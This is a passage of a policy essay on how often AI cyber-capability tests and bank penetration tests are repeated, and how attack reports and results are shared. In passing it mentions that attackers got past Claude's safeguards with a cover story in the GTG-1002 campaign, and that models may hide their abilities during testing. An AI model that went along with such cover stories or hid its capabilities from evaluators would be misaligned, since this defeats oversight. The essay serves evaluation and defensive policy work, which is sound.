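Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review of the system card. The evidence he quotes includes another 16-hour exercise, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals.

| Result | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 |
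| Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 |
| Best feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |

The model also overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant. Mowshowitz thinks such a modest improvement probably did not cross the threshold. But he expects a step change at some point, when somebody finds a way around the models' weaknesses, and he doubts that this method will "catch that day in advance". He also wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's decision.

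His doubt is well founded, because comparing each model with the previous one makes it easy to approve a long series of small improvements. If each of five models were 10% better than the one before, the fifth would be 61% better than the starting model, though no single comparison would look alarming. The three measures in the table also changed by different amounts. Between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, the estimated time saved nearly doubled, while the best feasibility score stayed low and hardly changed. How large the change seems could therefore depend on whether the reader cares more about speed or feasibility.

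Because the feasibility scores were low, a sharp increase would be visible, but only if testers use the method that produces it. Teams in this exercise had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, so better tools could improve the results without any change to the model, after Anthropic had already made its decision. In cyber testing, a new scaffold called Project Naptime improved GPT-4 Turbo's results in the same way.

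Before the next exercise, Anthropic could publish the feasibility score that would count as crossing CB-2, which would answer part of the criticism. It could also fix the tools and repeat the exercise with Mythos 5.2 and new participants. A much higher score would show that the November result had understated what the model could already do.

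## How often the rules require a new test: European banks and AI developers

Anthropic decides for itself when to repeat an exercise like the one with Mythos 5.2. Regulators tell large European banks when to test, and they check how the banks do it. EU law lets a bank go up to three years between full tests. AI developers have promised to test much more often, but mainly when they have a new model, and few of their rules require a new test when attackers' methods change.

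### One bank test from start to finish

Regulators call the full version a threat-led penetration test. Testers break into a bank's live systems by copying attackers who might plausibly target that bank. The Bank of England has used such tests since 2014 in its CBEST programme. The European Central Bank and national central banks later published a common European framework, TIBER-EU. The EU then made the tests compulsory for its most important financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022).

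The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which copies TIBER-EU's method and division of roles. A test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank appoints a small control team to run the test in secret, under a code name. It has six months to submit a scope, approved by its management, that lists the critical functions the testers will attack, such as payments. The bank has to consider how much each function matters to the financial system as well as to its own business.

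An outside company then spends about four weeks writing a threat-intelligence report on that bank. The company looks for weak points an attacker could use and works out who would probably attack and how. It may start from a general description of threats to the country's financial sector, but it must add intelligence about the bank itself. A bank that last tested three years ago therefore doesn't get the same attack again.

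The intelligence company proposes scenarios with different attackers and methods, and the head of the control team chooses at least three. One may be based on a threat nobody has seen yet, if experts expect it to develop, but the others have to come from the intelligence. The speculative scenario lets a bank prepare for attacks that are not yet in MITRE's catalogue. In early 2025, a bank could have used it for an AI agent that runs most of an intrusion. After the GTG-1002 campaign that September, the same scenario could count as an observed threat.

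Human testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. An outside team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The bank's defenders don't know about the test, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. Unlike the scripted attacker in MITRE's product tests, the testers can change their approach. The control team and the authority's test managers can approve changes to the plan. The intelligence company stays available in case the testers need newer information.

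If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to the next system, so that one strong defence doesn't stop them from testing the defences behind it. But a bank can't treat the whole attack as proof of what an outsider could do, since the testers may have needed help at the hardest step.

The bank tells its defenders about the test only after the attack ends. Within ten weeks, attackers and defenders replay what each side did, so a defender can see, for example, which alert should have revealed the intruder. They also work together on weaknesses the test exposed and on anything the testers could not try. The bank then writes a plan to fix the problems that names a cause and a responsible person for each.

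| Stage under the EU rules | Time |
|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope | Up to 6 months |
| Threat-intelligence report | About 4 weeks |
| Covert attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Replay and joint review | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end |

These stages take about a year if the bank uses all the time allowed, not counting planning and approvals. British tests take about as long. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participants, gives indicative times that total 34 weeks, but an average project length of 9 to 12 months.

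### How long a bank can wait

DORA's Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a threat-led test at least every three years. The authority can ask a particular bank to test more or less often, depending on the bank's risks and circumstances. Banks also have to run simpler tests in between. The *DORA* guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, lists yearly tests of critical systems, and tests after incidents or major changes to a bank's technology.

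CBEST doesn't set a fixed interval between tests. The regulators regularly agree which firms to test and can request a test after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one. This gives the regulators more freedom to respond to events, but a firm can't predict its next test from the calendar.

If an EU bank tests exactly every three years, its latest full threat-intelligence report will be 18 months old on average. The testers' habits can be older still. DORA lets some firms use their own staff as testers if they hire outsiders for every third test, so nine years could pass between outside teams. The largest banks must use outside testers every time, and the intelligence company is always external. In Britain, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), a summary of recent results, strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between tests, and regulators will ask for reasons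 when a firm keeps the same one.

### What the British tests keep finding

The summary, published in January 2026, covers 13 tests. The testers imitated states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They most often got in through suppliers, by deceiving staff or by misusing an insider's access. For the first time, the Bank of England matched their methods to ATT&CK. It counted 469 successful uses of attackers' methods, or about 36 per test.

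Most of the weaknesses were ordinary:

- computers without security updates, or with inconsistent settings
- weak passwords, and passwords stored in spreadsheets or shared folders
- staff and administrator accounts with more access than they needed
- monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack or the theft of data
- networks without proper barriers, for example between systems under development and live ones
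- helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was calling

American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that gaps in basic cybersecurity persist even in some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions.

This makes the three-year interval look less reckless. Attackers' methods may change every few months, but many of them still depend on the same mistakes. A bank that learned in 2023 that its staff kept passwords in spreadsheets did not need new threat intelligence in 2024 to know that the practice should stop.

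The results may also fail to show how the bank would cope with newer methods. If a stolen password is enough to reach the payment system, testers have little reason to try anything new. Speed is a particular concern, because a bank whose defenders had several weeks to notice a human team can't assume they would notice an agent that finished overnight, as GPT-6.2 Astra could on AISI's Zero Energy network.

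The Bank of England announced in November 2026, a year after Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, that its 2027 operational resilience stress test will include threats from advanced AI (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The test examines how firms would handle a cyber incident and the disruption that follows. The regulators are also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents.

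### When AI developers have to test again

A developer's safety framework is usually a voluntary promise that the company can rewrite. Anthropic put three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was still the current version in early December. Anyone comparing these rules therefore has to specify which version they are using.

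Anthropic's main calendar rule concerns its Risk Reports, which set out how dangerous its models might be and why it considers the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, version 3.0 of the RSP committed the company to publishing one every three to six months. A new report may not involve new tests, since Anthropic can reuse existing results, but someone has to review the old evidence by a set date. The August 2026 report also discusses unreleased models, which testing only before public releases would miss.

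Anthropic also tests new models as they appear, as it did with Opus 5.5 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. An older version of the policy, from October 2024, called for a full new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing or six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective computing combines the computing used in training with improvements in method. Under the six-month rule, a model could come due for reassessment even if Anthropic had not trained it further.

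The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a new assessment mainly when a model or people's access to it changes. OpenAI has to assess each new frontier model it plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier, including one it uses only internally. It also has to assess smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and major changes in access, such as releasing a model's weights or allowing users to fine-tune it. The framework itself is due for review at least once a year.

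Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the February 2025 version, the company replaced these intervals with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It also introduced an alert threshold, a test score set low enough to give warning before a model could reach the dangerous level between tests. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

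Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign agree to run lighter tests at set points during a model's development, defined by time, computing used or changes in who has access, and to complete a full risk assessment before release. They must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update in some cases, for example if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

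The Code also requires an earlier update if the company has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include more powerful tools, larger computing budgets, serious incidents, and developments that make the old tests a poor guide to the real world. A new attack method could qualify, but the Code relies on the company to notice it.

The Code calls for state-of-the-art elicitation methods that reduce the chance of underestimating a model's abilities, including when the model hides them. Testers can adjust the computing budget, scaffold, tools and instructions, or fine-tune the model. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve, and the tools and scaffold that ordinary users are expected to have.

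That minimum rises as attackers improve, so a company can't keep meeting it with the same scaffold. The requirement's weakness is that it depends on someone knowing what attackers can do. Two companies could follow the Code in good faith and still choose very different budgets, and the one with better information about attackers would probably have the harder test.

### The developers' own advice on threat models

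The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) advises developers to update their threat models continuously in response to threat intelligence, capability assessments, security research and incident reports. It also advises them to revisit their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and resources, and to consider recording which test corresponds to which threat.

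Recording which threat each test assumes may be the most useful of these suggestions. If a developer records that a test assumes a novice with a chatbot, it can tell immediately which test needs attention when novices are reported to be using agents. Without that record, the developer may only have a general sense that its tests are getting old.

The advice is weaker on timing, since "continuously" sets no deadline. Some of the suggested sources also change slowly. The forum recommends Mandiant's yearly report on real intrusions and the OWASP Top 10, a list of common web security flaws that its publishers usually revise every three or four years. It also suggests learning from past disasters such as the 2017 NotPetya attack and the 1988 Morris Worm. These incidents can help a developer imagine how bad an attack could be, but they don't show how attackers use AI.

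Some of the company thresholds on the forum's list depend on what other people can do, which is another reason to keep threat models current. Amazon's threshold counts only help that goes "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so a model may fall below it without changing if a free tool catches up. Meta asks whether a model can find and exploit critical flaws before defenders fix them, so an unchanged model may reach Meta's threshold if defenders get slower at fixing flaws.

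The thresholds also focus on unskilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use AI, even though such groups could do the most harm. A developer that follows its framework closely could miss news about a state espionage group because no threshold refers to one.

### Which rules respond to attackers

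| Rule | Calendar date | New model, changed system or jump in ability | Change in attackers' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Regulators' cycle, with no set number of years | Firm can ask for a test | Regulators can request a test after an incident |
| DORA | Full test every 3 years, critical systems yearly | Simpler tests after major changes | Tests after incidents; authority can shorten the interval |
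| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months (version 3.0) | Tests of new models | Considered in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Yearly review of the framework | New frontier models, unexpected gains, wider access | Not among the listed triggers |
| Google DeepMind's framework (February 2025) | "Regularly" | Possible exceptional jump | Not among the listed triggers |
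| EU Code (July 2025) | Updated report every 6 months, with exceptions | Material change in abilities, tools or computing | Serious incidents, or developments that undermine old tests |
| Frontier Model Forum's advice (February 2026) | Continuous | New capability assessments | New threat intelligence and incident reports |

Only the Frontier Model Forum's advice treats a change in attackers' behaviour as a trigger in its own right. That advice is the least binding entry in the table, and the trigger leads to a new threat model, which may not lead to a new test. Among the stricter rules, the EU Code comes closest to having such a trigger.

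For banks, the incident trigger usually applies after something has already gone wrong. An attack on one bank is a good reason to test that bank again, but it may be just as relevant to its competitors. The EU authorities could use their power to shorten the interval between tests for those competitors. Otherwise, each bank's test will include the new attack method only when the next threat-intelligence report is due.

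Developers have a similar gap with models already on the market. When Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, other companies' existing models had not changed, so a rule that requires tests only for new models gave those companies no reason to test again. But the attackers' scaffold might have made those models more dangerous than earlier tests had suggested.

### How much changes between tests

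At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, the length of cyber task a model can complete grows over *t* months by a factor of:

2^(t/4.7)

The table also shows the growth at METR's 3.6 months.

| Time between tests | Growth with a 4.7-month doubling time | Growth with a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 6-fold | 10-fold |
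| 36 months | 200-fold | 1,000-fold |

At the slower rate, if a model could do a one-hour task at the time of one test, its successors could do a task of about an hour and a half three months later, and one of 200 hours (five working weeks) three years later. A bank would learn little about the stronger model from a scenario written for the weaker one. Attackers don't become 200 times as dangerous, though, because a longer task isn't proportionally more harmful and defenders can use the same models.

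The same formula shows how low to set an alert threshold. Suppose a developer wants to add safeguards before its models can complete a 40-hour attack. If it tests every six months, it should act once a model can complete an attack of about 17 hours, because ordinary progress could raise that to 40 hours before the next test. The threshold drops to about 7 hours if it tests every year, and to 12 minutes if it tests every three years.

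An alert threshold of 12 minutes would be useless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had a horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025, so the developer would have had to treat almost every later model as dangerous. A long interval between tests therefore leads to either constant false alarms or a real danger that nobody notices in time.

The calculation assumes steady growth. If capability jumps eightfold from one model to the next, even an alert set at 17 hours could come too late, because a model just below that threshold could be followed by one that manages about 130 hours. Testing each new model before it is widely used protects against this better than shortening the interval between tests. Testing on a fixed schedule is more useful for catching gradual improvements in scaffolds and prices, which can happen without a model launch.

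### Frequent light checks or rare thorough tests

A bank test can find problems that a lighter check would miss, because it covers staff, suppliers and computers together, and its 12-week attack leaves time for patience and mistakes. It is also expensive, and it is risky because the testers work on live systems and could cause an outage or damage data. The European Commission therefore limits the tests to firms important enough to justify the expense and risk. An AI developer could repeat a set of short cyber tasks every month with a small fraction of the effort, but would learn little about whole attacks.

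This example uses invented numbers to show what each kind of test contributes. Suppose a model or its tools could become dangerous at any time of year. A thorough yearly test detects the danger 95% of the time, and a light monthly check 60% of the time. The table gives the average delay before the developer finds out, under two assumptions about why the light check misses the danger.

| Schedule | Light check fails at random | Light check can never detect 40% of dangers |
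|---|---|---|
| Thorough test once a year | 6.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Light check every month | 1.2 months | Never finds 40% of them |
| Both | 1.1 months | 3.0 months |

The light check seems more likely to have a blind spot than to fail only through bad luck, and repeating it doesn't fix a blind spot. A monthly test of phishing emails, for example, will never show whether an agent can reach the payroll file. If the check failed only through bad luck, repeating it would solve most of the problem, and the yearly test would add almost nothing.

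Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. This rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to a closer look, but not if it automatically stops a release. Developers may be tempted to raise the alert threshold after a few false alarms, which would defeat the purpose of checking often.

Combining the two makes sense, and both DORA and the EU Code already do so in their own ways. An AI developer could run light checks on every new model, and every few months on models already in use, including one or two complete attacks to reduce the blind spot. It could reserve the thorough test for large gains in ability, but run one at least once a year. Like a bank, it should start each thorough test with a new threat-intelligence report, because putting more effort into last year's scenarios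 would mostly give a more precise measure of the danger at that time.

The schedule would still need a rule for responding to news about attackers. For example, a developer could promise to review its threat model within two weeks of a credible report that attackers had used AI for a stage of an attack that the threat model listed as manual. If that assumption proved wrong, the developer would have another month to retest its most capable available models with a copy of the attackers' scaffold. Having deadlines matters more than their exact length, because a developer busy with its next launch can always put off an update that has no due date.

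## How attack reports and test results are shared

A developer that has promised to review its threat model after a new kind of attack can do so only if it learns of the attack. Someone else usually finds out first and may have good reasons not to share the information.

Suppose a criminal's AI agent breaks into a hospital's network. Within hours, investigators have the internet addresses the agent used, and other hospitals can block them. Over the next few weeks, the investigators work out how the agent got from a receptionist's computer to the patient records. A testing institute then builds a simulated hospital to find out which models can do the same, and has results some months later.

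| Information | Who has it first | Who needs it | Harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a current attack, such as internet addresses | Victims, security companies, AI companies | Other possible victims, within hours | The attacker learns what defenders know and changes it |
| Attackers' methods | Investigators, AI companies | Test writers and defenders | Other criminals copy the method before victims have fixed the weakness |
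| Test designs | Institutes, testing firms, developers | Other testers, and anyone checking the results | Models learn the answers; some tasks could instruct attackers |
| Test results | The same organisations | Governments, defenders, customers | Attackers learn which model to use |

Test writers need the methods in an attack report and have little use for the addresses, which an attacker can replace in minutes. A report on methods is still useful when it is a few weeks old, so there is time for repairs before publication. Gambit, for example, published its technical report on the Mexican breach 45 days after its first post. AI companies can also report methods, as Anthropic did in its work with Verizon and MITRE on banned accounts.

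### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. Defenders had up to four days to read it before anyone could download the model.

The institutes worked this fast by using two existing tests. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. A model earns credit for each stage between triggering a flaw and running its own code on the target. The other was The Last Ones, AISI's test of a 32-step attack on an office network. CAISI supplied a comparison of Chinese and American models over time, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes did not publish which institute ran which test.

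| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws the model used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. Its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

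To compare models over time, CAISI puts them all on one scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time (10 to 1). Most models' scores are based on many benchmarks, but Kimi K3's is based on ExploitBench alone, so NIST gives it a wider margin of error.

The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They did not elaborate, but a plausible reason is that whoever runs a model's servers can record every task a tester sends. AISI would lose little if The Last Ones leaked, since the best models had nearly completed it, but much more if a new range did. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once it had the weights. The institutes also tested fewer subjects because they worked quickly.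 CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had covered software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyber.

Publishing the results probably helped defenders more than attackers. The results identified Kimi K3 as the strongest open-weight model tested and showed that it would attempt an attack when told to. An attacker can learn that by trying the model for an afternoon, but a hospital can't easily run a simulated intrusion to find out what it may soon face.

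*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) points out that the institutes did not name the American models. OpenAI reported a score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, close to the American average, so Sol may be one of them. Readers shouldn't have to guess, because a gap between two models means little unless they know how old the stronger one is. US policy may explain the omission. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

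### The American classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and electronic spying, consults other officials and then determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

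The order also sets up a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, not biology.

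The White House announced on 3 August that its AI framework was ready. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

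Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under freedom-of-information law on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Among other things, it wanted to know the participating companies and the legal basis, according to its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The government sent 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except the names of two officials who had joined the discussion. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that by early November the administration was refusing to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

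The refusal itself contained some information, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

- the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
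- 28 messages to AI companies, from 25 June to 17 September, about which partners could use a covered model before its release

Officials were already approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The earliest message is dated one day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The government withheld the framework partly on national-security grounds that apply to classified information, which seems to conflict with the August report that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the report may have been wrong.

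None of this shows what the benchmark contains or when anyone last changed it. The order directs agencies to "maintain" the process but sets no schedule. At METR's 3.6-month doubling time, the length of task models can complete roughly doubled in the four months after the August deadline. The NSA may have kept pace, since it has excellent information about attackers, but outsiders can't tell.

An outdated benchmark would matter because test results seem to affect what companies can sell. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June and the approval OpenAI received in July before it released GPT-5.6 widely. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its description of a de facto licensing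 system. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

### When secrecy was useful

VandeHei's article also contains the best recent argument for keeping some results secret. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work. Some officials feared China would steal it.

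In December the NSA publicly urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption and published instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some widely used encryption, and that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected. Organisations can act on this information without knowing how the attack works. Announcing the weaknesses early, with the mathematics included, would have helped attackers before anyone had a plan for replacing the encryption.

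There are strong reasons to keep the encryption finding secret, because it gives attackers most of what they need for an attack and replacing encryption takes years. A score on a simulated office network is far less useful to an attacker, so the administration's reasons for hiding the encryption work don't justify hiding the date of a benchmark.

### What AI companies tell each other

Companies have a private channel for information they won't publish. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety and security information, which the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed six member companies in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

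The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* divides shared information into three categories. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate AI models. Capabilities of concern include a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

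This should help companies protect their models, but it is less useful to test writers. The GTG-1002 campaign, for example, doesn't clearly fit the "threats" category, because the AI model was the attackers' tool and not their target. Anthropic could still share the cover story that got past Claude's safeguards as a vulnerability, and Claude's part in the intrusions as a capability of concern. But there is no obvious category for the detail a tester most wants, which is how the attackers' scaffold passed work from one stage to the next. The agreement also covers only member companies, which don't include Moonshot, so AISI and independent testing firms have to get the same information some other way.

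The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting. Companies report an incident to an authority after it happens, within a set time. Voluntary sharing can happen earlier and in both directions, for example when a developer briefs an agency on a new threat model or early red-teaming results. The Forum wants clearer legal protections so that companies feel able to share voluntarily.

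Such protections may let companies speak more freely to the NSA, but test writers outside government learn nothing from those conversations. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages American companies to give the government information about threats, partly by shielding what they share from public release. In October 2026 the administration cited that law as one of its reasons for withholding the AI framework records.

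### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Companies that exchange jailbreaks also need to agree on which ones matter. When Anthropic made its model Claude Fable 5 available again in July 2026, after the export controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for measuring a jailbreak's severity. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Quartz (2026) lists four factors:

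- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do
- how many kinds of task it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily others could discover it

A jailbreak's score can fall even if the jailbreak still works. In an example from Anthropic, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, helping an attacker find a software flaw before it was public would have given them a major advantage, but the same help would add nothing now because ordinary scanners and existing models can already find it. Kimi K3.1 Pro could lower jailbreak scores for a whole model in the same way. It is free to download and matches Claude Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges, so jailbreaking Mythos 5 for that sort of attack now gives an attacker little extra.

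A severity score therefore needs a date and a current capability test. If the companies measured a jailbreak's benefit to attackers against what attackers could already do in 2025, they would rate too many jailbreaks as severe. The scale would still be better than counting jailbreaks, because a count gives a jailbreak for writing rude poems the same weight as one for breaking into a bank.

### MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI

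MITRE's ATLAS is an open catalogue of attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data, and has the same structure as ATT&CK. Sundar (2024) explains in *More Threat Informed in More Ways With More Defenders* that ATLAS case studies come from both real incidents and red-team demonstrations. A weakness that researchers have demonstrated can therefore enter ATLAS before any criminal has used it, whereas ATT&CK requires a recorded attack.

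In 2024, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set out to give organisations a way to share AI incidents, including failures of privacy and fairness as well as security. It has since added techniques, case studies and a way to filter techniques by maturity. Recent public figures on how many organisations contribute incidents are hard to find, so it is difficult to judge whether the scheme is widely used.

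The Center already ran a similar scheme, the Sightings Ecosystem, for ordinary cyberattacks. Organisations volunteer records of techniques they have seen attackers use. The Center removes identifying details and combines the records into totals, so victims can contribute without embarrassing themselves. But the totals leave out the order of events, so a tester who wanted to build a whole attack would also need at least a few anonymised accounts of complete intrusions.

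### How much longer do secret tests last?

People who favour open tests can cite the Kimi K3 assessment, because any laboratory with access to the model can run ExploitBench and check the institutes' figures. Critics usually object that a public test soon loses its value. OpenAI had already replaced ExploitBench's tasks by 1 September, 40 days after the assessment came out.

David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, calls public cyber benchmarks "useless" in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. He says his company's agents beat every one of them within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. Slater sells an alternative, but GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the original ExploitBench supports his complaint that the benchmarks are saturated.

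The effect of a leak is easy to calculate. If a model would really solve a share *s* of the tasks, and has memorised answers to a share *c* of the ones it would otherwise fail, its measured score is:

s + c × (1 − s)

| True success rate | Score after half the missing answers leak |
|---|---|
| 30% | 65% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% |

The leak halves the gap between any two models' scores and makes the weakest models look much more dangerous than they are. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this errs on the side of caution until every model scores near 100%, when the test stops giving warnings. An outdated secret test makes the opposite error, because it can clear a model that today's attackers could use to do serious harm.

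Keeping a test secret prevents its answers from entering training data, but the test can still become outdated in other ways. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy even though it had almost certainly never seen a solution. When models improve this fast, secrecy may keep a test useful for only a few more months.

How much published tests could teach attackers depends on the subject. ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, and a map of a fictional company is little help against a real one. The case for secrecy is much stronger in biology, where a set of difficult laboratory questions with correct answers could give attackers exactly the knowledge they lack.

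### Letting outsiders check a secret test

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a reasonable argument for the American process. It says a government benchmark that can detect when a model becomes dangerous is a sturdy foundation for reviewing models, which is true if the benchmark works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI results on faith in an institution. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could have prevented.

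The government could answer much of this criticism without publishing any tasks. It could release the date the threat model was last revised and the threat model itself, including who the attacker is, what access and budget the model gets, and which defences are running. AISI and CAISI came close to this with The Last Ones. They published its size, the time an expert would need, the limit of 100 million tokens and the absence of active defenders, so readers can see that a good score doesn't prove a model could beat an alert security team. The share of tasks the best model solves would also be worth publishing, because it would show whether the test was nearly saturated.

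A published revision date can be misleading, since an agency could change one task and call the whole test revised. Digital fingerprints would make that harder. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. If the NSA published one for each of 50 secret tasks, and 45 were the same a year later, everyone would know that most of the test was at least a year old. Trivial edits would also change the fingerprints, so someone would still have to look at the tasks.

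That job could go to vetted testers with security clearance. AISI is an obvious candidate because it already works with CAISI and has its own private ranges. If the NSA's benchmark cleared a model that did well on AISI's newest range, one of the tests would probably need review. It is unclear whether the American rules allow this. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI published results for two OpenAI models on 1 December, so any ban can't cover every model at every stage.

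Vetted reviewers could become too close to the agency they check, and they couldn't show the public their evidence. Publishing old tasks once nobody needs them would let everyone else judge for themselves, but the wait could be long because old tests such as The Last Ones stay useful for testing open-weight models.
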